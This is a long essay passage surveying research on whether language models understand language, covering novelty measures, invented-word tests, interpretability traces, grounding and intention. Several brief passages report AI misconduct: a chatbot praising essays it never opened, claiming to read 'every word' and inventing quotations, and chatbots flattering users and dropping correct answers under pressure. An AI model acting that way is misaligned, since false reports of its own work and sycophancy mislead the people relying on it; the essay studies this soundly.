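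New strings are also easy to produce. If English has about 10³⁰ possible sentences of 20 words, nearly every sentence of that length is new, including the dull ones. A person complaining about a late train will probably say a sentence that nobody has said before.

One remedy is to compare texts by meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used a program that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each output they found the 100 closest passages in the training text and compared them with it in more detail. They then calculated

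calibrated similarity = similarity of the output to its closest match ÷ typical similarity of new human text to its closest match

If a model's output scores 0.66 and new human text typically scores 0.60, the ratio is 1.1, so the model's output is slightly closer to its training text than new human text is.

Davydov and colleagues tested two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the SmolLM models continued documents that people had written, they scored about 1 for novelty, the same as people, and the SmolLM2 models scored slightly lower. Both families produced less novel text when they had nothing to continue. Instruction tuning made their output more novel, which counts against the view that later training only makes a model better behaved. Gibberish would also score as novel, because it is unlike anything in the training text, so the researchers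 repeated the analysis with only correct answers to mathematical and factual questions and acceptable rewrites of existing texts. They found that novelty varied with the task.

Another remedy is to ask good readers. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers examine passages of fiction from the New Yorker and from language models, expression by expression. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and it made sense both by itself and in context. Of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, the writers judged about 91% not to be creative. But they found only about 7% of all the expressions original, and novel strings were more likely than familiar ones to be judged creative. Still, about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here",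 which a human author made from very ordinary parts.

More novel strings were less likely to fit their context in the stories by OLMo and its successor, but not in the human stories. These models seem to have made less sense when their wording was more unusual. In a smaller test, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the human authors' odds of producing a creative expression. Each model wrote only five passages, and one of GPT-5's included a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". The writers were judging style, so the results don't show much about whether a model can have a new idea in science or mathematics.

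### Invented words

Counting strings can show that a model isn't copying, but not what it is doing instead. To study that, researchers give models made-up words, as Jean Berko did with children in her wug test.

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) studies how models turn adjectives into nouns. English has two common endings for this, "-ity" and "-ness", as in "availability" and "selfishness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, so a speaker forming a noun from a new one has to choose.

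The researchers invented 200 adjectives, such as "tegornable", "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none of them occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They recorded which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability, then compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs fitted to the same text. One program worked out rules, such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*", and used the most reliable rule that applied. The other stored the adjectives themselves, compared each new one with all of them, and chose the ending whose examples were most similar in total. For each program, the researchers tried counting every word once and counting it as often as it occurred in the text.

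| Adjectives ending in | Rule program's best match with GPT-J | Analogy program's best match with GPT-J | GPT-J's match with people | GPT-4's match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89% | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 66% | 69% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 66% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Rules and analogy predict the same noun in the first two rows, so those rows can't distinguish between them. In the other two rows, analogy did better. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program predicted "-ity", but GPT-J chose "-ness", apparently because "manipulativeness" occurred 1,544 times in its training text, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity".

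Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules here, even for regular words. Their better evidence is that GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones even when the ending was completely regular. Someone adding "-ness" by rule has no reason to be surer of "selfishness" than of a rarer word in "-ishness". The table alone is weaker evidence, because the analogy program's lead over the best rule program was not statistically significant for adjectives in "-ive". Neither program could predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices in the variable classes, so GPT-J may have been doing something that neither captures.

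The study also asked twenty-two native speakers to choose between the same nouns. The analogy program matched their choices best when it counted each word once, however common it was, whereas GPT-J and GPT-4 both gave extra weight to common words. Repeated exposure to a word like "manipulativeness" evidently strengthens a model's preference for "-ness" much more than a person's. As a result, GPT-4 matched people's choices on the variable adjectives less well than choosing at random would have. Even if people and models both work by analogy in such cases, they don't use their examples in the same way. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and current models may behave differently.

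### Word pairs and missing constructions

People order familiar pairs such as "bread and butter" from memory and unfamiliar ones by general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, looked for the same division in eight language models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. For each of 594 word pairs, they calculated the probability each model gave to both orders. They then tested how well these probabilities agreed with the order people usually write and with the order the general preferences favour.

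In all eight models, the usual order mattered and the general preferences had no detectable effect. This was true even of pairs like "alibis and excuses", which a college student may have come across only once and which people therefore order largely by general preference. This is good evidence that these models relied on their training text where people would have relied on something more abstract.

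But a pair that is rare for a student may not be rare for a model. In the formula used earlier for "bishops and seamstresses", general preferences carry as much weight as *k* past encounters. If *k* is 10 and a student has met "alibis and excuses" once, general preferences supply 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, of the student's expectation. If a model has met the pair 1,000 times (an invented figure), general preferences supply 10 ÷ 1,010, or 1%, of the model's. The student and the model could therefore follow the same procedure and still look very different. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tested no truly new pairs, so they can't tell a model that has no general preferences from one that has them but doesn't need them.

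A better test is to remove a pattern from the training text and see whether the model learns it anyway. Houghton and colleagues describe such a test by Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, who trained models on about as many words as a person hears. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days" but not "a five beautiful days". The models learned this difference even when Misra and Mahowald had deleted every phrase of the first kind, apparently from similar phrases such as "a few days". *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for the order of words before or after a noun, as in "these two red mugs". The researchers removed all noun phrases with more than one modifier, so the models had no examples of these orders to retrieve, yet they still came to prefer the orders that people prefer.

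Models also resemble people in treating very common phrases as units. Listeners are slow to notice "of" in "kind of" and "up" in very common phrases such as "pick up". In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) trained a simple program to recognise the word "up" from a model's internal activity, then tested it on phrases like "pick up". The more common the phrase, the less its "up" looked like an ordinary "up", even in models trained on only 150 million tokens. How predictable "up" was after the verb had a less consistent effect, which was reversed in one model. The models had no separate store for phrases built in, and learned to handle "pick up" as something close to a unit simply because it occurs so often.

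*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several languages and model families, models reliably prefer the conventional order of word pairs but are less consistent in reflecting how strong the convention is.

These results don't all point to one process, and the categories may be less separate in a neural network than their definitions suggest. Xiaoyu Jian and Christopher Manning reported in 2026 that GPT-2 learned what distinguishes classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, slightly before it learned the quirks of individual verbs. They took this as a sign that it learns abstractions first. In *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), Houghton and Kapatsinski then simulated learners that could only memorise. Each kept a separate record for every verb and never compared one verb with another.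 By the same criteria, the version least sensitive to individual examples seemed to learn the abstractions first in 85% of runs. This happened because the test counts verbs as falling into classes as soon as the differences between classes are consistently larger than those within them, however tiny both are, whereas it counts individual verbs as distinct only once their differences reach a fixed size.

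Houghton and Kapatsinski add that the question may be badly posed for networks, because the same parameters store information about both "give" and verbs of giving as a class. Of the five senses of pattern recall, statistical generalisation fits the evidence best. It looks like verbatim retrieval when a phrase is very common, like analogy when a few frequent neighbours dominate, and like a rule when all the examples follow the same pattern.

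### Tracing a computation

Researchers can also look inside a model while it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Single units in a network usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the substitute is only an approximation, they then strengthened or suppressed those features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as expected.

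When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it could have relied on a memorised sentence linking Dallas with Austin. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently worked out the state on the way to the answer. But there was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contributed.

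Writing a rhyme takes more preparation. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". One might expect it to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. Instead, it proceeded as follows:

1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" became active.
2. At the line break, before the second line had begun, these activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
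3. The "rabbit" features influenced the words in between. They promoted features for comparisons, for example, which helped to produce "like".
4. When the line reached its end, they made "rabbit" the most probable word.

Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers also inserted an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. Still, one clear case refutes the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can't prepare for later ones. Preparing for later words makes the words in between easier to predict.

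To add 36 and 59, Claude used two methods at once. One estimated the sum by combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other worked out the exact last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in some other way. The people who defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made were similarly unreliable about their own reasons.

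The exact route depends on lookup-table features, which pair the last digits of two numbers with the last digit of their sum. This is retrieval, and most adults also know by heart that six and nine make fifteen. But Claude also used the stored fact where it could hardly have memorised the whole answer. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to supply the year. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, and the same feature for 6 plus 9 helped to produce "1995". When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model wrote "1998". A small memorised table can therefore be part of a general method.

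The same study traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used features that all three languages share, and separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English example, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Stitching together observed strings wouldn't produce this result, since the three prompts have no words in common.

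Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples because the method worked on them. They say it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. The traces show that such computations occur in Claude, but not how much of its ordinary output depends on them.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Whether mechanisms like these amount to understanding depends on what we mean by understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the long-standing philosophical view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

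For Beckmann and Queloz, conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing. Their main example is a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in an earlier Claude model in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under different descriptions, in different languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. A sceptic can object that any good predictor will contain something that correlates with the bridge, just as a barometer contains something that correlates with rain. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the feature must also affect what the system does. When Templeton's team forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Features don't reach this level in normal use, but the experiment shows that this one affects what the model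 writes about the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of how those facts change. In a simplified picture, strong activity in the direction that represents the bridge triggers activity in the directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". The model can then use these facts in any relevant sentence, regardless of the words used to mention the bridge.

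Principled understanding means finding a rule that covers many facts, so that a model no longer has to remember each one. The clearest evidence comes from grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They showed it about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After much more training, it began to get nearly all the others right. The researchers worked out that it had learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and add them by rotation, and that it then gradually lost the memorised answers. The network moved from recalling answers to using something very like a rule, with no change in its training goal. But it was tiny and did nothing else, so we can't infer that chatbots find such a compact method for most of what they do.

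Beckmann and Queloz stress that models also memorise passages, count word sequences and rely on shallow correlations, and that these methods survive alongside better ones, as with the two routes from Dallas to Austin. They therefore think we should ask which mechanism a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than whether models in general understand. This seems right, and it matters in practice. A person who solves ten problems by a sound method will probably use it on the eleventh, but a model may switch to a shortcut without any sign in its answer. People also switch to shortcuts, as the soup and the stove showed, but we know much more about when to expect it of them.

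Their account depends on the view that understanding consists in grasping connections. Someone who agrees with Bender that understanding also requires referring to the world or having something to communicate can accept all these findings and still deny that models understand.

### The proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence against mere retrieval comes from models solving problems that nobody had solved before. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitable grid give slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs stays below any fixed power of *n* larger than 1, such as *n*^1.01, once *n* is large enough. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified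 the proof. The training text can't have contained the disproof, though it surely contained Erdős's opinion that the conjecture was true.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest puzzles in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture for years and was in a good position to recognise a borrowed construction. She said that the proof uses a completely new one, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post "The Mathocalypse".

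A system might also reach a new result by trying possibilities blindly, but this is unlikely to work when there are too many to try. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that another AI result, a counterexample to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra, is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Long proofs also seem unlikely to be found this way. If a proof takes 20 steps and each could use any of 1,000 known results, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. Even a system that makes millions of attempts and keeps only those that pass a check must be very good at choosing which ones to make.

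These results rule out retrieving a stored answer, but whether they rule out recombination depends on the size of the pieces. Every step in a computer-checkable proof follows a fixed set of logical rules, so at that level every such proof recombines known parts, whoever wrote it. At the level of whole methods, Moshkovitz's remark suggests that at least one proof of 2026 went beyond existing ones. Much human mathematics doesn't go that far. Nobody concludes that Andrew Wiles was parroting other mathematicians, though he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s largely by combining and extending methods they had developed.

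"It only recombines known methods" is therefore a weak objection to a proof. The harder part is choosing which methods to combine, and a model might do that by analogy with earlier problems or by a statistical sense of what tends to work, as mathematicians often do when they follow a hunch. A finished proof doesn't show how the model chose, just as "Could you pass the salt?" doesn't show how the diner composed it. The detailed traces of Claude follow a much smaller model doing tasks such as completing a couplet or adding two numbers, and nobody has yet traced a model's search for a proof in the same way.

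## What understanding may require besides fluent speech

A father says "The kettle is hot" every morning when his daughter reaches across the worktop, usually while thinking about something else. The family's parrot has learned the sentence and says it whenever the kettle clicks off. A woman who is moving house tells a language model that she has just made tea and asks whether she can pack up the kitchen. The model replies, "Leave one thing for now. The kettle is hot."

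The three sentences are identical, so we can't tell from the words which speakers understand them. Most people would say that the father does and the parrot doesn't, but even specialists disagree about the model. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers. Asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense, 51% said yes. The disagreement is partly about what models can do and partly about what counts as understanding.

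### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models can't understand concerns reference, the link between words and what they are about. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

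The octopus copes with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", a reply B often gave to messages with similar words. Then a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. The meaning of an expression is its connection with what people use it to get across, and what they get across concerns something outside language, such as a kettle, a bank account or an imaginary world.
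2. To understand an expression is to work out from the words what the speaker is trying to get across.
3. A system trained only to predict text receives only the form of language, meaning the marks or sounds.
4. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out how it connects with anything outside language.
5. So such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), M ⊆ E × I, each joining an expression e to a communicative intent i. The father's sentence belongs to several pairs, because he can use it to make his daughter pull back her hand or to tell a guest that there is water for tea. Its conventional meaning, roughly that the kettle has a high temperature, stays the same across these uses. Bender and Koller think a model trained on form learns neither the intents nor the conventional meaning.

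Bender and Koller's argument depends mostly on the claim that form alone contains too little information to learn meaning from. They imagine training a system on every Java program people have posted online, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one. They also imagine training a system on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asking how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair and say that this is the point, because the training data lacks what the system would need.

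But text contains more clues about the world than these examples suggest. Bender and Koller acknowledge that programmers often post tests alongside their programs, listing inputs with the outputs they should produce, so a learner could find out something about what programs do. They reply that a person would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests. English is full of similar clues, in recipes, repair manuals and complaints about burns from hot kettles. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that the lists of numbers language models use to represent words can be matched to those separate vision models use to represent pictures, closely enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. Apparently "kettle", "steam" and "cup" are related in text much as kettles, steam and cups are in pictures.

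Some philosophers have used such structural matches to answer the octopus argument, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Others think a match isn't enough. The blog post *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding* calls the structure that text shares with the world a "formal shadow" of the things described, and holds that models depend on meanings that exist only in the heads of the people who wrote the text. Similarly, a street plan with no names on it may fit Lisbon perfectly, but somebody still has to connect it to Lisbon. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that text-only models refer to things, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that form contains too little information, since the plan would still be very useful to anyone in Lisbon.

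Bender and Koller also used the story to make a prediction, which has failed. When they gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller thought a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with people, making it something like Block's lookup machine. They didn't allow for a system that generalises well enough to answer new questions.

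The failed prediction doesn't refute the argument. As *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out, the claim that form can't teach meaning doesn't by itself predict how well a model will do at tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller similarly said that if a program learned to translate accurately after seeing only separate texts in two languages, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who reasons this way can keep the claim, but it then rests on the definition of meaning, and good performance isn't evidence for or against it.

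### Meaning as a network

In the essay *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), Manning rejects the definition and suggests that meaning comes from understanding a word's connections to other things, whether objects or other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what "shehnai" means, and would have a better one after hearing it played. Someone who knows only that it is like an oboe also has some idea. Someone who has met the word only in a novel, where shehnai players sit outside a house before a wedding and a man dislikes the wail, understands it less well but knows something about weddings that the person who held the instrument may not.

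Manning treats understanding a word as a matter of degree, and he has no doubt that models learn meanings. This is more moderate than the position he seemed to take in Weil's profile, where a word's meaning consisted only of the contexts it appears in. The essay attributes that definition to modern language-processing research in general, while Manning's own proposal also counts a word's connections with objects as part of its meaning. He adds that the meanings models learn are often very incomplete and need sensory data to fill them out.

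*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model trained on text might learn a good deal about sense even if its words didn't refer directly to anything.

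People who deny that models understand may point to the word "tickle", an example Mitchell and Krakauer use when describing that view. We know what a tickle is because we have bodies, and understanding the word means connecting it with a sensation, not with another word. A text-only model is missing something here, but a person born without a sense of smell can understand "The milk smells off" well enough to throw the milk away. That person is also missing something, and we would say that they understand the sentence less fully than other people, not that they are parroting it.

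Manning's view also explains what the parrot in the kitchen lacks. The parrot does connect words to the world, because it says the sentence when the kettle clicks. But that is its only connection, and it involves the sentence as a whole, so the parrot can't use "hot" for a bath or "kettle" for one in a shop window.

### Elms, beeches and Peano

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Many people can't, but they still mean elms when they say "elm". If such a person points at an elm and says, "That's a beech," we take them to have said something false about the tree, rather than something true about whatever tree they vaguely had in mind. Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on its history in a community and partly on experts, to whom everyone else defers.

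*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this to models. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone. Luke differs because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from consists of words people have used to refer to things, rather than bare form, and this history may be enough to make the model's words refer too.

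They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most of us would accept that he was referring to Peano, even though he is as isolated as the octopus.

This is a good parity argument against one objection. If people can refer to elms that they couldn't pick out, a model's inability to pick out a kettle doesn't show that its word "kettle" refers to nothing. But the argument gives less support to the claim that models understand, because somebody who can't tell an elm from a beech is a standard example of a person who only partly understands the word "elm". Deference lets us talk about things we know little about because somebody else knows more. Mandelkern and Linzen carefully limit their question to whether a model's words refer, and don't ask whether the model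 itself refers to anything.

The parrot is also a problem for the argument. It learned "kettle" from people whose use of the word goes back to kettles, so if a word's history were sufficient, the parrot would be talking about the kettle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that speakers must also intend to use a word as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he wouldn't be using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some implicit intention of this kind may be necessary, so the dispute about reference is partly about intentions. Children evidently have such an intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

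### Pictures and sensors

The octopus argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller say that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data also included something outside language, and leading chatbots now learn from images as well. In one common method, developers train a model to match pictures with their captions. The model learns to give a photograph of a kettle and the word "kettle" similar lists of numbers. It can then find the kettle in a new photograph, or count the jumping dogs. It may sometimes do this badly, but it can recognize kettles by sight, which Putnam couldn't do with elms.

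In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think that pictures matter less than they seem to. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to the senses, links to other words, and agreement between people in conversation. They argue that the one that matters here is whether a system's internal states are about things in the world. Having a camera or a body doesn't guarantee this. An electric kettle with a thermometer and a loudspeaker could announce "The kettle is hot" and always be right, but nobody would say it understands.

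They also argue that neither is necessary. When training favours answers that people rate highly, the facts can influence which internal states survive. If raters reward a model for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia and mark it down for saying Sydney, the fact that Canberra is the capital is part of why the model ends up as it does. The answer is ingenious, but it depends on what the raters reward. People also like flattery, and to the extent that they reward it, training ties the model's states to what pleases people rather than to how things are.

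### What a speaker is trying to do

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends. When the father tells his daughter "The kettle is hot", he intends her to believe that it is hot. He also intends her to recognise this intention, and he expects her recognition to be part of her reason for believing it. If he leaves an oven glove next to the kettle and hopes she will work out for herself that it is hot, he is trying to influence her but he isn't telling her anything.

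A speaker can mean more than the sentence literally means. In a 2025 lecture, Bender gave the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes. The first says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the second replies, "I didn't say that." By saying yes, the speaker commits only to the claim that it is raining, and the listener has to work out whether the answer was also advice.

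In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark describes conversation as a joint activity, like playing a duet. A remark is in effect a proposal, and it succeeds only when the listener has taken it up and both people have some evidence that they understand each other. They get this evidence from nods, answers, puzzled looks and questions like "Which kettle?" In Clark's example "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the speaker relies on the listener to work out that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat, a meaning no dictionary lists.

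### Whether "fine, thanks" has an intent

Even everyday speech that seems thoughtless can have a communicative intent, since Bender and Koller count simply socialising as one. Suppose a woman with a headache passes a colleague who asks how she is, and she says "Fine, thanks" without slowing down. She wants to return the greeting and get to her desk, not to make him believe that she is well.

She need not be thinking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish explicit intentions, which a speaker could put into words, from implicit ones. On their view, a speaker has an implicit intention to communicate a thought if having that thought explains what she says. We can look for such an intention by considering what she would have said in a different situation. If the woman's doctor had asked the same question, she would have mentioned the headache. If her colleague had stopped and said "Really?",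 she would have given a different answer. The customer who tells a waiter "You too" after "Enjoy your meal" had no purpose that those words would serve, except perhaps a general wish to be polite.

The father may sometimes speak from habit too. One morning he may forget to switch the kettle on and still say that it's hot. But if his daughter touches the cold metal and looks at him, he can see his mistake and take back what he said. The parrot can't do this. It may well want something when it speaks, such as company, but it isn't trying to get anyone to believe anything about the kettle.

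Bender and Koller let the octopus succeed at small talk for much the same reason. They say such chat mainly serves a social function, so it needn't depend on facts about anybody's surroundings. Exchanging pleasantries is therefore the easiest part of conversation to fake, and we learn the least from it about what a person understands.

### Whether a model has intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what models write is meaningless because models have no communicative intentions, explicit or implicit. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, even though everyone around her can see a cricket bat, so her intention seems to decide which meaning "bat" has. A model, they say, has no intention that could decide this. It converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever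 kind is in question, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. They add that Sita consults her beliefs about stations and trains when she gives someone directions on the New York subway, whereas a model has no such beliefs and picks its next token partly at random.

The argument depends on claims about how models work, and some of these are out of date or wrong. "Bat" starts as the same list of numbers each time, but the network changes that list according to the surrounding words, so the animal and the piece of sports equipment end up with different representations. Training also isn't just prediction once reinforcement learning begins. The features for Texas that helped Claude connect Dallas to Austin look a lot like an inner state that explains what the speaker says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these features aren't a thought about Texas because nothing connects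 them with the place, but that is again an objection about reference.

They also observe that a network of this type can't detect whether its numbers stand for words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But a single cell in Sita's brain can't detect whether the signals it receives began in her ear or her eye, and we don't conclude that Sita can't tell hearing from seeing.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without an intention behind it. Someone who says "left" when they mean right has still said "left". Stone and Stojnić describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had not opened, told her it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these statements false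 only because they mean something. The argument is convincing, but if a sentence can be meaningful whatever produced it, the meaningfulness of a model's sentences is no evidence that the model understands them.

There is better evidence that models register what other people are trying to do. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, recorded the internal activity of six models as they read messages. A simple program could tell from this activity whether the sender wanted recognition for something or an evaluation of it. It worked for all six, and also for base models. Three of the six still tended to respond wrongly, for example by criticising the code of someone who only wanted to share a finished project. Bender and Koller define understanding as getting from the words to the intent, and these models apparently get some of the way. But the study covers only a couple of contrasts between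 intents, and a model doesn't always use the information that a researcher can extract from it.

Having an intention of one's own is a further step, and training a model to achieve things in conversation seems to produce at least part of what that requires. Suppose a company trains a model to book restaurant tables by telephone and rewards it when the booking is correct. If the restaurant repeats "five" when the request was for four, the model corrects this to "No, four", because such corrections led to the right bookings in training. Something in the model now steers the conversation so that the listener ends up with a particular belief, and it tries another way when the first one fails. The woman in the corridor has an intention of this sort when she says "Fine, thanks".

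Skinner, who reduced intention to the consequences of past remarks, would presumably have said that nothing is missing. Grice would have asked for more, since his speaker also intends the listener to recognise the speaker's intention. The booking model might work well without representing that. A trained model's goal is also open to question. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots praise work more highly when the user has a stake in it, and abandon correct answers when challenged. Such a model may have something close to an intention to please, while the user thinks it intends to inform.

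By Clark's standard, models are still poor partners. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that they check for mutual understanding much less than people do, and tend to assume it instead. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar problem in tasks that a person and an AI system did together by exchanging messages. The AI often failed to clarify what it meant even when asked, and kept to its old assumptions after the person had corrected a misunderstanding. Both the people and the AI checked less when they couldn't see the same scene, though the researchers had expected them to check more.

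Further training might remove these weaknesses, so they don't show that a model could never take part in a joint activity. But removing them would create another problem. *Is That Clear?* warns that people who have answered a model's questions may feel that it has understood them and check its answer less carefully, even when the answer is wrong.

### Brandom's parrot

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It is as reliable as any person, and its words have the direct link with things that the octopus lacked. Yet it doesn't understand what it is saying. It doesn't know that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green, or that anything scarlet is red.

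For Brandom, understanding a claim means knowing what would be a reason for it, what follows from it and what it rules out. The father knows that if the kettle is hot, somebody probably switched it on recently, his daughter shouldn't touch it, and it isn't full of ice. The parrot says the sentence at the right moments but knows none of this.

A text-only model is nearly the reverse of Brandom's parrot. It can't respond to a red thing or a hot kettle, but it can say a great deal about what follows if one is present. Nobody in the woman's kitchen had mentioned heat, so the model had to get from tea to boiling water, from boiling water to a hot kettle, and from the kettle to a cardboard box.

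Whether this is enough depends on which version of the theory one accepts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) uses Brandom's division of the theory into weak, strong and hyper-inferentialism. In the weak version, knowing what follows from a claim is necessary for understanding it but may not be sufficient. In the strong version, which Brandom holds, this knowledge is sufficient if it includes the steps from seeing something to making a claim and from accepting a claim to acting on it. In the hyper version, knowing the steps from one sentence to another is sufficient by itself. A text-only model could at most satisfy the hyper version, whereas one that also takes in images might satisfy Brandom's.

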